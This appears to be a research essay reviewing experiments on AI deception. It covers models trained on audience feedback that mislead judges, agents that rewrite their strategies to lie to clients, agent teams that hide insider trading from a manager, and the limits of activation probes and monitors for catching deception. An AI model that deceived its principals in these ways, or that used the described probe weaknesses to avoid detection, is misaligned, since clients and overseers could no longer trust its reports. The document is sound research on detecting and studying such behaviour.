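The argument about the analyst pipeline rests on three claims that experiments can check:

- Optimizing a system on people's responses can make its output more misleading.
- The misleading can belong to the whole system and not to any one component.
- This can happen without any component representing the deception.

Some researchers have studied these claims by optimizing a single model on an audience's responses. Others have compared teams of agents with single agents, without optimizing either.

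### One model and its audience

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages and write computer programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

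The models' accuracy didn't improve, so general improvement can't explain this result. The human judges were in a hurry and might have caught more errors with more time. Each answer came from a single model, so the experiment can't show whether misleading can be a property of a whole system.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, replaced the judges with a simulated market. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news events. The model wrote two versions of each message. Twenty simulated people, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a different biography, read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also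 learned to predict what the simulated people had thought. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent rise in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. These figures sound more dramatic than the results behind them. No actual sales took place, and the 6.3 percent gain means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of its contests against the untrained one. The increases in deception are relative to low starting rates.

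Two of the three pairs also combine results from different training runs. Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales came from training on the preferred pitches alone, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing came from text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9 points. In the elections, the 4.9-point gain was Llama's and the 22.3 percent rise was Qwen's. The table shows matching results for text feedback.

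| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with misstated or invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Falsehoods usually increased, but the increases didn't closely match the gains in success. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more deceptive while winning hardly any more contests, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

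### How El and Zou scored deception

A larger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with the product description, biography or news article behind it and flagged problems. In one example, a trained model's pitch for a watch case mentions soft silicone, which the product description does not. The case may well be made of silicone, so some of the claims flagged because the model had no basis for them may be true. In another example, a post about a bombing in Quetta wrongly raises the death toll from 78 to 80.

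El and Zou labeled 100 messages by hand to check the scorer, and their labels matched the scorer's on 88. For deceptive marketing, they matched on 18 of 20. That is decent agreement, but deception is so rare that small errors matter. If the scorer wrongly flagged one pitch in a hundred, those errors would account for nearly half of Llama's starting rate of deception.

El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products it had not seen in training, and ran the scorer three times. In two of the runs, the scorer flagged 26 of Llama's pitches before training and 26 after text feedback. In the other run it flagged 18 before and 28 after, which accounts for the entire 14.0 percent rise in the summary. The evidence on Qwen's social media posts is much better. The scorer flagged about 17 of them before text feedback and about 49 after, and repeating the scoring hardly changed these numbers.

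El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more contests. On average, deceptive marketing rose by 18 percent, but election disinformation did not rise. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 77 percent with text feedback and fell by 12 percent without it. Whether optimization increases falsehood therefore seems to depend heavily on the audience and the training method.

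In one test, real people compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to its 55.9 percent with the simulated audience. The simulation therefore predicted which model people would prefer, but the test doesn't show whether false claims caused that preference.

Most of Llama's improvement must have come from changes such as a livelier style or more detail, not from false claims. The scorer flagged only 2.6 percent of the pitches Llama wrote after training. Even if all of those had won, the others must have won nearly 55 percent of their contests with the simulated audience.

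That leaves two explanations for the extra falsehoods. Invented claims may have won contests because the audience believed them, or they may have come along with another trait that the audience liked. For instance, a model that learns to include more detail will probably invent more of it. El and Zou can't distinguish these explanations because they compare the success of whole models, not of misleading and accurate pitches for the same product. The test for function, which repeats the training with an audience that can check the claims, could distinguish them. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize invented claims because they know things that simulated users don't.

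### Agents that decide to deceive

The training in *Moloch's Bargain* changed the models without any person or model having to work out why a message won. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do work this out. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's business. Each agent has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and schedule. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o, acting as an auditor, also sees the profiles and counts deceptive claims.

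After a session, the agent reads the transcript, writes down a lesson, and uses it to rewrite its own strategy. The underlying model doesn't change. The table shows the results for agents whose instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a deceptive claim | Turns with a deceptive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
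| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |

All six models won more bids and deceived more after one revision. Before the revision, they had already made deceptive claims in at least 84 percent of sessions while losing nearly all their bids. Deceptive claims per session rose only slightly, from between 3.0 and 3.6 to between 3.4 and 3.9. Such a small increase seems unlikely to have multiplied the wins several times over. The agents may have learned to lie better, as Ying and colleagues believe, but they had also seen their rival's bid, which may have helped them write a better one.

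Ying and colleagues also steered some agents toward honesty and others toward deception. Gemini won every bid after revising its strategy toward honesty. The auditor still found deception in about 40 percent of its turns and counted more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims. These agents therefore weren't honest, and their success can't show how much an agent gives up by being honest.

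Ying and colleagues also tried strategies from one scenario in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every bid with strategies steered toward deception, while Qwen won about two thirds with one steered toward honesty, a difference of about three bids. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Their experiment can't establish that because it included only one revision after one session.

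The study by Ying and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether the agents represent the deception. It classified the lessons that agents wrote for themselves. When nobody steered them, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 percent of cases and Qwen in 60 percent. The agents could also identify their own deceptive claims, and under neutral guidance they identified all those the auditor had found.

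The written lesson is an input to the agent's next strategy. If an agent writes that it should overstate its experience and then does so, the lesson represents that the claim is false and helps produce the claim. Under the definition used for the analyst pipeline, that is enough to represent the deception, even though a model's account of its own reasoning can be inaccurate.

Agents steered toward deception were worse at reporting it. Gemini and Qwen acknowledged only about 70 percent of the deceptive claims the auditor found. Ying and colleagues think these agents rationalize their behavior and come to deceive themselves. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent instructed to deceive its client may keep deceiving when asked about its conduct.

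*Evolving Deception* supports the claim that optimization can increase deception, but weakens the claim that no part of the system needs to represent it. This may depend on how the system learns, since an agent that writes out a strategy has to describe the deception in order to adopt it, while tuning based only on the number of renewals requires no such description.

Agents may have an incentive to deceive without benefiting from deception. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players. Copies of Llama 3.2 played every role. The impostors rarely lied outright and mostly gave vague or hedged answers. They gave more of these answers when under suspicion, but doing so was not reliably linked to winning. Each game started afresh with random roles,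 so successful evasions could not become more common from one game to the next.

### Teams with a business goal

None of these experiments used a composite system. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on twelve tasks, using five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy responds to a client's request for a business plan. Each request resembles a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company, such as the one against Countrywide Financial for discriminatory lending. The team's managers, specialists and interns email one another, and one of them writes the plan. The single agent receives the same request with a list of roles and acts out the discussion by itself.

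A panel of seven models scored each plan from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, teams scored higher than single agents on business value and 2.92 points lower on ethics. Single agents refused more of the requests, and refusals scored close to 7 for ethics. With refusals excluded, the teams still scored 2.27 points lower. Shen and colleagues also paid people to rate 74 of the plans without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' plans averaged 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' plans 0.72.

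These numbers don't measure deception. The ethics scale's eight headings cover matters such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy, but not honesty. A bank that openly charged poor borrowers more would score badly without misleading anyone.

Some of the plans would still have misled people. In one, a team advised a bank to hold financial education events to find profitable low-income borrowers, while building a "defensible community engagement narrative". Attendees would presumably have thought the events were for their benefit. But the team openly told the client what the events were for, so it proposed a deception explicitly rather than misleading the client by accident.

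The transcripts help explain how the teams differed from the single agents. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections or searching the web, simply did them. Agents that considered the whole request were more likely to object, but their colleagues often ignored their emails. Colleagues also stopped writing to agents that refused to take part. Some agents that recognized a problem added a caveat to the plan instead of opposing it. The single agents always considered the ethics explicitly.

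The teams' failures thus depended partly on the division of work, as did the loss of the client's second shop in the pipeline of narrow agents. But in these teams some agents identified the problem, and the team didn't act on their objections. Someone examining every agent would have found those objections, but would have found nothing by examining the pipeline's ten honest analysts.

Shen and colleagues generated 90 teams that varied in structure, size, roles and lines of communication, and in some teams they instructed a number of agents to ignore ethics. Teams with more of these agents scored worse, while changes in structure had only a slight effect. This comparison is among teams, so it doesn't contradict the gap between teams and single agents, but it suggests that the agents' own dispositions account for a good deal of what a team does.

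### A recommender that promoted false news

One of the two software tasks involves misleading readers directly. A project manager agent divides the work of writing a news recommender among several coding agents. The program has to choose 50 articles that attract as many views as possible, with less than 5 percent misinformation. Shen and colleagues used a collection of real and fake news and gave the fake articles more views on average, so the program could not fully achieve both aims.

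With Opus 4.1, the teams' programs attracted more views than the single agents' programs. They also scored 0.142 lower on an ethics measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the share of misinformation rises. Shen and colleagues describe one pair of runs in detail:

| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation among the 50 articles | 20% | 88% |
| Total views | 2.7 million | 4.1 million |

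According to the team's documentation, the program should minimize the spread of misinformation, but its code raised an article's priority score if the article was likely to be misinformation. That likelihood made up 70 percent of the score, and the articles with the highest scores went at the top. Different agents had written the documentation and the code, and neither had seen the other's work.

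Of the team experiments, this one comes closest to a whole system misleading people when no part intends it. A publisher who trusted the documentation would have a false belief about the program, and the publisher's readers would get mostly false articles. The mistake also increased views, but nothing had selected it for that reason. It looks like an ordinary misunderstanding, because the same documentation also describes the program as a misinformation detector, and a detector that passes suspicious articles to a moderator should list the worst ones first.

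The mistake could have acquired a function later if the publisher had tried several such programs and kept whichever attracted the most views. The publisher would probably have kept this one, just as the shopkeeper kept the heavy scale, but the experiment ended before any such choice.

The experiment is also not a clean case of misleading without representation, because the program calculated a misinformation score for every article and used it to decide what readers saw. The score represented falsity, although no part of the system seems to have represented that readers would believe the articles.

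In another run, the agent responsible for the evaluation script came up with a strategy that maximized misinformation, although it had no instructions about misinformation. It asked a second agent, which had written a more balanced ranking method, to approve the script. The second agent approved it without mentioning the conflict.

Every coding agent on the software teams already needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. Shen and colleagues leave dedicated monitoring agents and organization-wide rules to future work, so there is no measurement of how much a stronger review process would help. In the recommender example, a reviewer who read both the documentation and the code could have caught the error.

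### The gap between models

The difference between teams and single agents depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams' disadvantage on ethics fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other software task, which involves deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, it fell from 0.154 to 0.007. In the news recommender, single agents and teams both improved, but the gap between them remained.

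In the consultancy tasks, Shen and colleagues found a large gap in ethics between single agents and teams with Claude Sonnet 4, but none with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-mini did worse on business value in teams, partly because the agents often failed to send emails in the right format. Dividing work among agents therefore does not always lead to the same failings. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra safety training for tasks involving email, which would explain why it did better in the consultancy tasks.

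Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy scenario 15 times. In the lending scenario, the most effective proposals came from teams and were also the least ethical. This suggests that a company that optimized a team through best-of-n selection, running it repeatedly and keeping the proposal with the highest business score, would tend to end up with the least ethical proposals. However, the ethics score doesn't measure deception, and a panel of models, rather than the people the plans would affect, judged the business value.

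### Teams that lie about a trade

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured deception by teams directly. It used a scenario that other researchers had devised for single models, in which an AI agent manages an investment portfolio. Public advice is to hold a stock, but the agent has a private tip about an imminent merger. It decides whether to trade and reports its reasons to a manager, who later asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand. No prompt tells the agent to use the tip, hide it, or deceive anyone.

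In the team version, Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena makes the trade and reports to the manager. Onyame and colleagues tested seven open models under four sets of instructions, ranging from "ethical" to "ruthless", and five kinds of pressure, such as a high risk of detection. They ran each combination 100 times, and another model judged the results.

| | Single agent | Team |
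|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Of those, hid the tip in the report | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those, kept hiding it when the manager asked | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Persistent deception doubled in teams, almost entirely because they traded on the tip more often. If they had traded just as often but lied only at the single agents' rates, their rate of persistent deception would have been 59.8 percent instead of 62.2. Single agents that traded on the tip already lied about it nearly every time, so the teams differed mainly in being more willing to make a trade they would need to hide.

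The roles may be responsible for this. Maya's job includes passing on relevant private market signals, so the tip reaches Noah and Elena as part of the team's normal work. A single agent has to decide for itself whether to take the tip into account. Giving Maya a role that doesn't mention private information could separate the effect of having colleagues from the effect of this job description.

Ethical instructions restrained single agents more than teams. In the setting that Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, the rate of persistent deception was 71 percentage points higher for teams than for single agents under ethical instructions, and 19 points higher under ruthless ones. Across all instructions in that setting, 87 percent of team runs ended in persistent deception, compared with 36 percent of single-agent runs.

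Unlike the analyst pipeline, this team has a member with enough information to recognize the deception. In the sequential version, Elena receives everything Maya and Noah wrote, including the tip, and then writes the report that leaves it out. In the other version, all three share a discussion. When the manager asks Elena whether she knew, the text she has been given contains the answer.

Some agents also knew in a stronger sense that they were deceiving. Onyame and colleagues publish one Llama model's private reasoning after the manager's question, in which the model writes that it acted on inside information and needs a deceptive answer, then decides to deny prior knowledge. The example does not show whether the model was working alone or in a team, but they also describe teams that settled on shared cover stories, which they call strategic deception by the group. It is at least as natural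 to call this deception by the agent that wrote the report, with help from the others.

Their attempt to prevent the deception supports the same conclusion. They trained the agents individually on general examples of honest behavior, none about insider trading. This reduced persistent team deception from 62 to 30 percent of runs, and a further stage of training reduced it to 15 percent. Part of the reduction came from fewer trades on the tip, which fell from 68 to 37 percent after the first stage. But if the deception had depended only on how the team combined honest contributions, making each agent more honest would not have helped so much.

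The study shows that a team can deceive much more often than one agent would, but not that the deception exists only at the team level.

### The combination that is missing

No experiment described here has optimized a team of agents on the responses of the people who receive its output. So none has shown that such optimization makes a team more misleading, let alone that it does so when no component represents the deception.

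| Study | What produced the output | Optimized on an audience's responses | Evidence on representing the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | One model | Yes | Does not show that it is absent |
| El and Zou | One model | Yes, mostly simulated people | Not tested |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent | Yes, one revision after a simulated client's choice | Agents wrote that they would deceive |
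| Milkowski and Weninger | Agents with opposed roles | No | The prompt told impostors to avoid detection |
| Shen and colleagues | Teams | No | Not tested, but some agents raised objections |
| Onyame and colleagues | Teams of three | No | The agent that reported had the tip, and one model stated its intent |

In both studies of cooperative teams, the goals came from prompts. Shen and colleagues gave the agents a client's request or a product description, and Onyame and colleagues gave them instructions that emphasized ethics or profit to different degrees. Every agent in such a team can read its goal, and a capable agent may work out that deceiving someone would help. The analysts in the tuned pipeline, by contrast, never learn that renewals matter. The team studies therefore can't show how often a system like that pipeline would mislead.

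If optimization can make one model more misleading, and dividing work among agents can make a team behave worse, then optimizing a team would plausibly do both. But these results don't show where in the team the deception would arise. Training in *Moloch's Bargain* could only change the one model that wrote the messages. In a team, the same pressure might change an agent until it represents the deception, or it might change only the selector or the order of the handoffs.

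The decisive experiment would have to keep the agents fixed and optimize only the way the system combines their work. CICERO's value filter comes closer to this than any of the teams, but its designers did not tune it on how much players were misled.

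## How to tell whether any part represents the deception

In the experiments with agents, researchers judged deception mostly from what the agents wrote. An agent's written reasoning may reveal a plan to deceive, but the absence of a written plan is only weak evidence that the agent had none. Researchers therefore also look for deception in the numbers inside a model.

### Reading a model's activations

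A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it turns every word, or piece of a word, into a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. Researchers collect activations from answers they have labeled honest or deceptive, then fit a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The commonest kind calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where the *h*'s are the activations, and fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that deceptive answers score high. Researchers often set the threshold so that only 1 percent of ordinary answers exceed it.

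Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared several detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. One was a probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), fitted to statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive. A newer probe reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" Another uses the probabilities the model gives to the answers to fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

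| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The models in the last column had learned to hide something. One assumed that every user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating users' sentences into French, but denied knowing their gender when asked. A language model that read these models' written reasoning did much better, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples whose reasoning stated the hidden belief.

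They also found an error in how the 2025 probe's published code set the threshold. The probe had seemed to catch 96 percent of lies in a role-playing test with 1 percent false alarms, but with the corrected threshold it caught 73.2 percent.

### What a probe has learned

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be honesty. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to push the group toward the wrong option. Other agents received the same instructions plus a note that they had decided to refuse. A published probe could not tell the colluders from the refusers. A new probe separated them perfectly, but mostly by detecting the instructions and the note. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random colluder above a random refuser, fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman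 removed the instructions from the text. Another probe, fitted to agents that chose freely under identical instructions, reached 0.73 with the instructions removed, so the activations do contain some information about the decision.

Probes can also detect obedience instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked for simple facts in a set format that only the wrong answers followed. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers as truer, and the exception failed other tests. They then fitted a probe to examples where following the instructions meant answering falsely. It scored at least 0.9 on their role-playing tests with all three models, though they expect other confusions remain.

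Deception that nobody requested seems harder to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception and between 0.53 and 0.72 on uninstructed deception. Deception in the analyst pipeline would be uninstructed, since nobody tells any part of it to deceive.

### Deciding which examples are deceptive

To fit or test a probe, researchers need examples they can label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that they don't yet have enough of them. The three work at Google DeepMind and care most about strategic deception, in which a system acts to give someone a false belief. To separate it from simpler kinds, they adapt a scheme from Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 book on animal deceit:

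- **Passive deception.** A stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect can't stop it from doing so.
- **Conditioned deception.** An opossum plays dead when threatened. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, whether or not it needs to go out.
- **Tactical deception.** A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who never folds.

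The dog's whining could also be tactical, if the dog does it to make its owner believe something. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably following a habit.

Smith and colleagues ask the same question about a system much like the pipeline. A model summarized loan applications, and a second copy decided each application from its summary. The training data rewarded the system for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavored nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons or may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. They would guess it was a habit, since the training was so narrow.

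The pipeline's selector, which forwards the highest estimate regardless of the client, seems closer to the stick insect. Smith and colleagues deliberately set such cases aside. They think developers can handle simpler deception by measuring behavior and retraining, but a strategic deceiver might subvert the measurement.

Smith and colleagues see two further problems with labels. First, a model may treat a scenario as fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to play a guard who must hide a security breach from the president, included stage directions about its posture. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario that Onyame and colleagues used with teams. Second, instructions may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it so hard to talk Gemini out of this that they doubt it was lying about its identity.

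Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by checking that their models used the hidden belief on unfamiliar tasks. But showing that a model believes something it denies is itself a kind of lie detection, so this method can only produce models whose lies have already been detected.

### Whether deception has one internal counterpart

Even with perfect labels, a probe could fail on new cases if models deceive in a different way each time. Smith and colleagues compare probes to police interrogation, which sometimes works because most liars are nervous, but a model may have no equivalent of nervousness.

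An extreme example is a program that looks up every reply in a huge table. Some replies might be deceptive, but nothing in the table would mark them as deceptive. A chess program is a more realistic example. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece uncovers an attack by another, and an opponent could learn to expect them. Yet the program may have no internal feature that represents discovered attacks. It searches through possible moves afresh each time, and the search often arrives at a discovered attack.

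A probe may be able to detect deception even if no part of the network represents it. Something in a network produces whatever the network does consistently, and a probe only needs a pattern that usually accompanies deception. Detectors often work. Cooney and colleagues tested four on 31 models told to lie, and all four generally did better on the more capable models. So the chess example isn't a reason to avoid trying probes on language models. But most of the successes come from models told to deceive, and these may share an internal pattern only because they were given that kind of instruction.

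The reply is weaker for the pipeline, because the selector resembles the chess program. The selection procedure makes the figures run high, and no agent needs to contain a representation of figures that run high.

### Why a clean result for every component is not enough

A perfect lie detector, one that always knows whether a model believes what it states, would clear every component of this system, even though the system misleads nearly every client. The analysts and the writer agent believe what they state, and the selector states nothing. Yet if the analysts' errors have a standard deviation of one point, the figure in the report would still be 1.54 points too high on average.

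Combining the agents' probe scores does not help if each agent is honest. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), by Rose, Cullen and colleagues, merges the probe scores of several agents into one group score. On each of the four models tested, the best method almost perfectly identified blackjack games in which agents were secretly signaling about the cards. But those agents were colluding, so there was something in them to detect. Merging the scores of ten honest analysts would only increase confidence that they are honest.

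With real probes, a clean result is weaker still, because monitoring more components requires stricter thresholds to limit false alarms, and stricter thresholds miss more deception. The pipeline has eleven agents besides the selector. If each agent's probe wrongly fires on 1 percent of honest reports, independently of the others, about 10 percent of honest reports will set off at least one probe. To bring that down to 1 percent, each probe could fire on only about one honest report in 1,100. The probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified work by agents, but it caught 56.8 percent of cases at a 2 percent false alarm rate and only 18.9 percent at 1 percent.

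That probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed transcripts that Gemini had produced. It may be useful for auditing transcripts, but it gives no direct evidence about what Gemini represented.

### When the score rises with overstatement

If the selector is a trained network, it is harder to rule out that it represents the deception. Suppose it scores each estimate by predicting renewal, and an engineer tests it on invented records for which she knows the true benefit. She finds that the more an estimate overstates the benefit, the higher it scores. She might naturally conclude that the selector has learned to recognize exaggeration.

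But the score would rise with overstatement even if the selector judged estimates only by their size. All ten estimates for a client are of the same true benefit, so the highest is always the most overstated. Comparing clients doesn't rule out this explanation either. If true benefits vary as much as the analysts' errors do, and the score rises in proportion to the estimate, the score has a correlation of 0.71 with both overstatement and true benefit.

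For the score, or some state behind it, to represent overstatement, three more things should hold:

- **It separates true figures from false ones.** The engineer can pair an estimate of 12 percent with records that support 12, and then with records that support only 6. If the selector's internal state is the same both times, it does not stand for overstatement.
- **The selector uses it.** If she alters the state directly and leaves the inputs alone, the selector's choice should change. Mohsin and Rahman likewise make causal claims only where they intervened on activations.
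- **It follows overstatement when the usual signs change.** A selector may favor estimates that skip a missing quarter, which normally run high. She can build records in which skipping the quarter makes the estimate too low. A selector that still prefers those estimates has learned about missing quarters, not about falsity.

Thormann would add that the state must be able to serve different aims. For example, if overstated figures began to lose renewals, the selector would have to be able to use the same information to avoid them.

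Tuning on clients who can't check the figures doesn't push the selector to develop such a state, because a true 12 percent and a false one bring in the same renewals. If a few clients can check, and cancel when they catch an exaggeration, a selector keeps more subscribers when it can detect which figures are exaggerated and which clients would notice. So occasional checking might be more likely than no checking to produce a component that represents the deception. This prediction is based on how the tuning works, and an experiment could test it.

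### A procedure for the whole system

Neither honest components nor a suspicious correlation settles whether any part represents the deception, so an investigator should start with the people who read the reports and look inside the components last.

1. **Measure what receivers believe, before and after.** Ask clients how much the product earns them, with a range, then show them the report and ask again. Compare both answers with the true benefit, which the company could estimate by switching the product off in randomly chosen weeks. Give other clients the average of all ten estimates instead, to show how accurate the reports could have been. Record the direction of the errors as well as their size. A client who moves from 0 to 10 percent when the truth is 6 is closer than before, but his new error favors the company.

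2. **Rerun the optimization with receivers who can check.** This is the test for whether misleading is a function: start from the original settings and see whether the reports still drift upward.

3. **Replace one component at a time.** Put back the selector from before the tuning, and measure clients' beliefs again. Then restore the tuned selector and replace the writer, and so on. In the simple pipeline, a selector that chooses at random removes the whole excess of 1.54 points, while taking away one analyst only reduces it to 1.49. With a single analyst, even the tuned selector does no harm, since it has nothing to choose between. If two components each push the figure up, replacing either may change little, so the investigator should also replace them in pairs.

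4. **Examine each component for the false claim and for the receiver's expected error.** Begin with what the component receives. An analyst that sees only its own work has no information about the selection. For simple code, read the code. For a language model, compare its activations when it handles the same figure in a true report and in a false one, with identical instructions, then alter any state that differs and see whether the output changes. To look for the client's expected error, use the dog test. Tell the writer that the client is skeptical, or has already renewed, and see whether the report changes in a way that only makes sense if the writer is tracking what he believes.

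The examination should include whatever does the tuning. If a language model rewrites the agents' instructions after seeing the renewals, it may have written down why the inflated figures work, even though the agents never see its notes.

An investigator can measure beliefs and replace components without a theory of what a model believes. These steps can show whether the system misleads, and which parts it needs to do so, even if every probe is unreliable. Only the last step depends on solving the problems that Smith and colleagues describe.

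### An experiment that would decide the matter

The procedure would work best on a system built for the purpose. Researchers could recruit people to run a simulated shop and pay them according to its profits. Each month, a participant would read a report on how much a paid service has added to sales, then decide whether to renew the service. The researchers would generate the sales records, so they would know the service's true effect.

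Ten copies of one language model analyze the records. The researchers never mention renewals to these agents, and they check beforehand that the estimates are right on average. A fixed template prints the chosen figure, so no writer agent can add to it. The researchers train only the selector, which scores each estimate separately, based only on the number, and initially favors neither high nor low estimates.

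The researchers train one copy of the selector on the renewals of participants who can't check the figure, and a control copy on those of participants who see the true effect before they decide. They leave a third copy untrained. New participants who can't check the figure then state their beliefs before and after reading reports from all three copies. The researchers repeat the training several times with new participants, because a single run might favor high figures by chance.

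If readers' errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the trained selector adds 1.5 points, about 40 readers per version would be enough to detect the difference in their beliefs nine times in ten. Training the selector would take many more decisions.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Reports from the trained selector mislead no more than those from the untrained one | Optimization on people's responses did not make this system misleading |
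| They mislead more, and so do reports from the control selector | Misleading is a by-product of something else that readers like |
| They mislead more, but reports from the control selector do not | Misleading is a function of the system, and no part of this simple selector can represent it |
| They mislead more, and the chosen analysts' activations suggest more doubt than the rejected ones' | The selector has found agents that did not believe their own figures, so the agents were not honest after all |

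The result in which only the control selector's reports stay accurate would be the strongest evidence for functional deception without a component that represents it. The researchers would not need to probe the selector, because a selector that receives one number at a time gives a true 12 percent and a false 12 percent the same score and so can't represent the difference. They would still need to probe the analysts, although those agents are the same in every version. If the analysts doubted the figures the selector chose no more than the ones it didn't choose, their doubts could not explain the result.

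Because real systems may use more capable selectors, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a network that sees all ten estimates and the analysts' notes. The network could work out roughly how far the highest estimate exceeds the truth by comparing that estimate with the average. If it misled readers, the researchers would have to test whether it represented the overstatement. A negative result would be weak evidence unless their tests could detect such a representation when one existed.

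To validate the tests, they could train another copy on a mix of participants who can and can't check its figures, and show it which are which. Its best strategy would be to send accurate figures to those who can check and inflated ones to the rest, so it would have to track who can check. If the tests found a state for overstatement in that copy but not in the one trained on participants who couldn't check, the negative result would be good evidence that the latter has no such state. If the tests found one in both, optimization would have produced a component that represents the deception, even though nobody asked for one.

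## Whether there is a deceiver after all

Suppose an investigator finds that the analyst pipeline's reports mislead clients, that the tuned selector's function is to mislead them, and that no component represents the deception. Someone could still reply that she looked for the deceiver in the wrong place, and that it might be the pipeline as a whole, the people who run it, or the process that tuned it.

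### Groups with views of their own

Some philosophers think a group can have beliefs and aims that its members lack. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Philip Pettit describes three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the original court used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant's confession was forced.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
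|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the court use inadmissible evidence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did someone force the confession? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Should there be a retrial? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the judges vote on the outcome, the appellant gets a retrial. If they vote on each ground and apply the law to the results, he doesn't, even though two of the three judges think he should. The court's view therefore depends on its voting procedure and may be one that most of its members reject.

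A group with a view is not yet an agent that could deceive anyone. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for agency, building on a book he wrote with Pettit:

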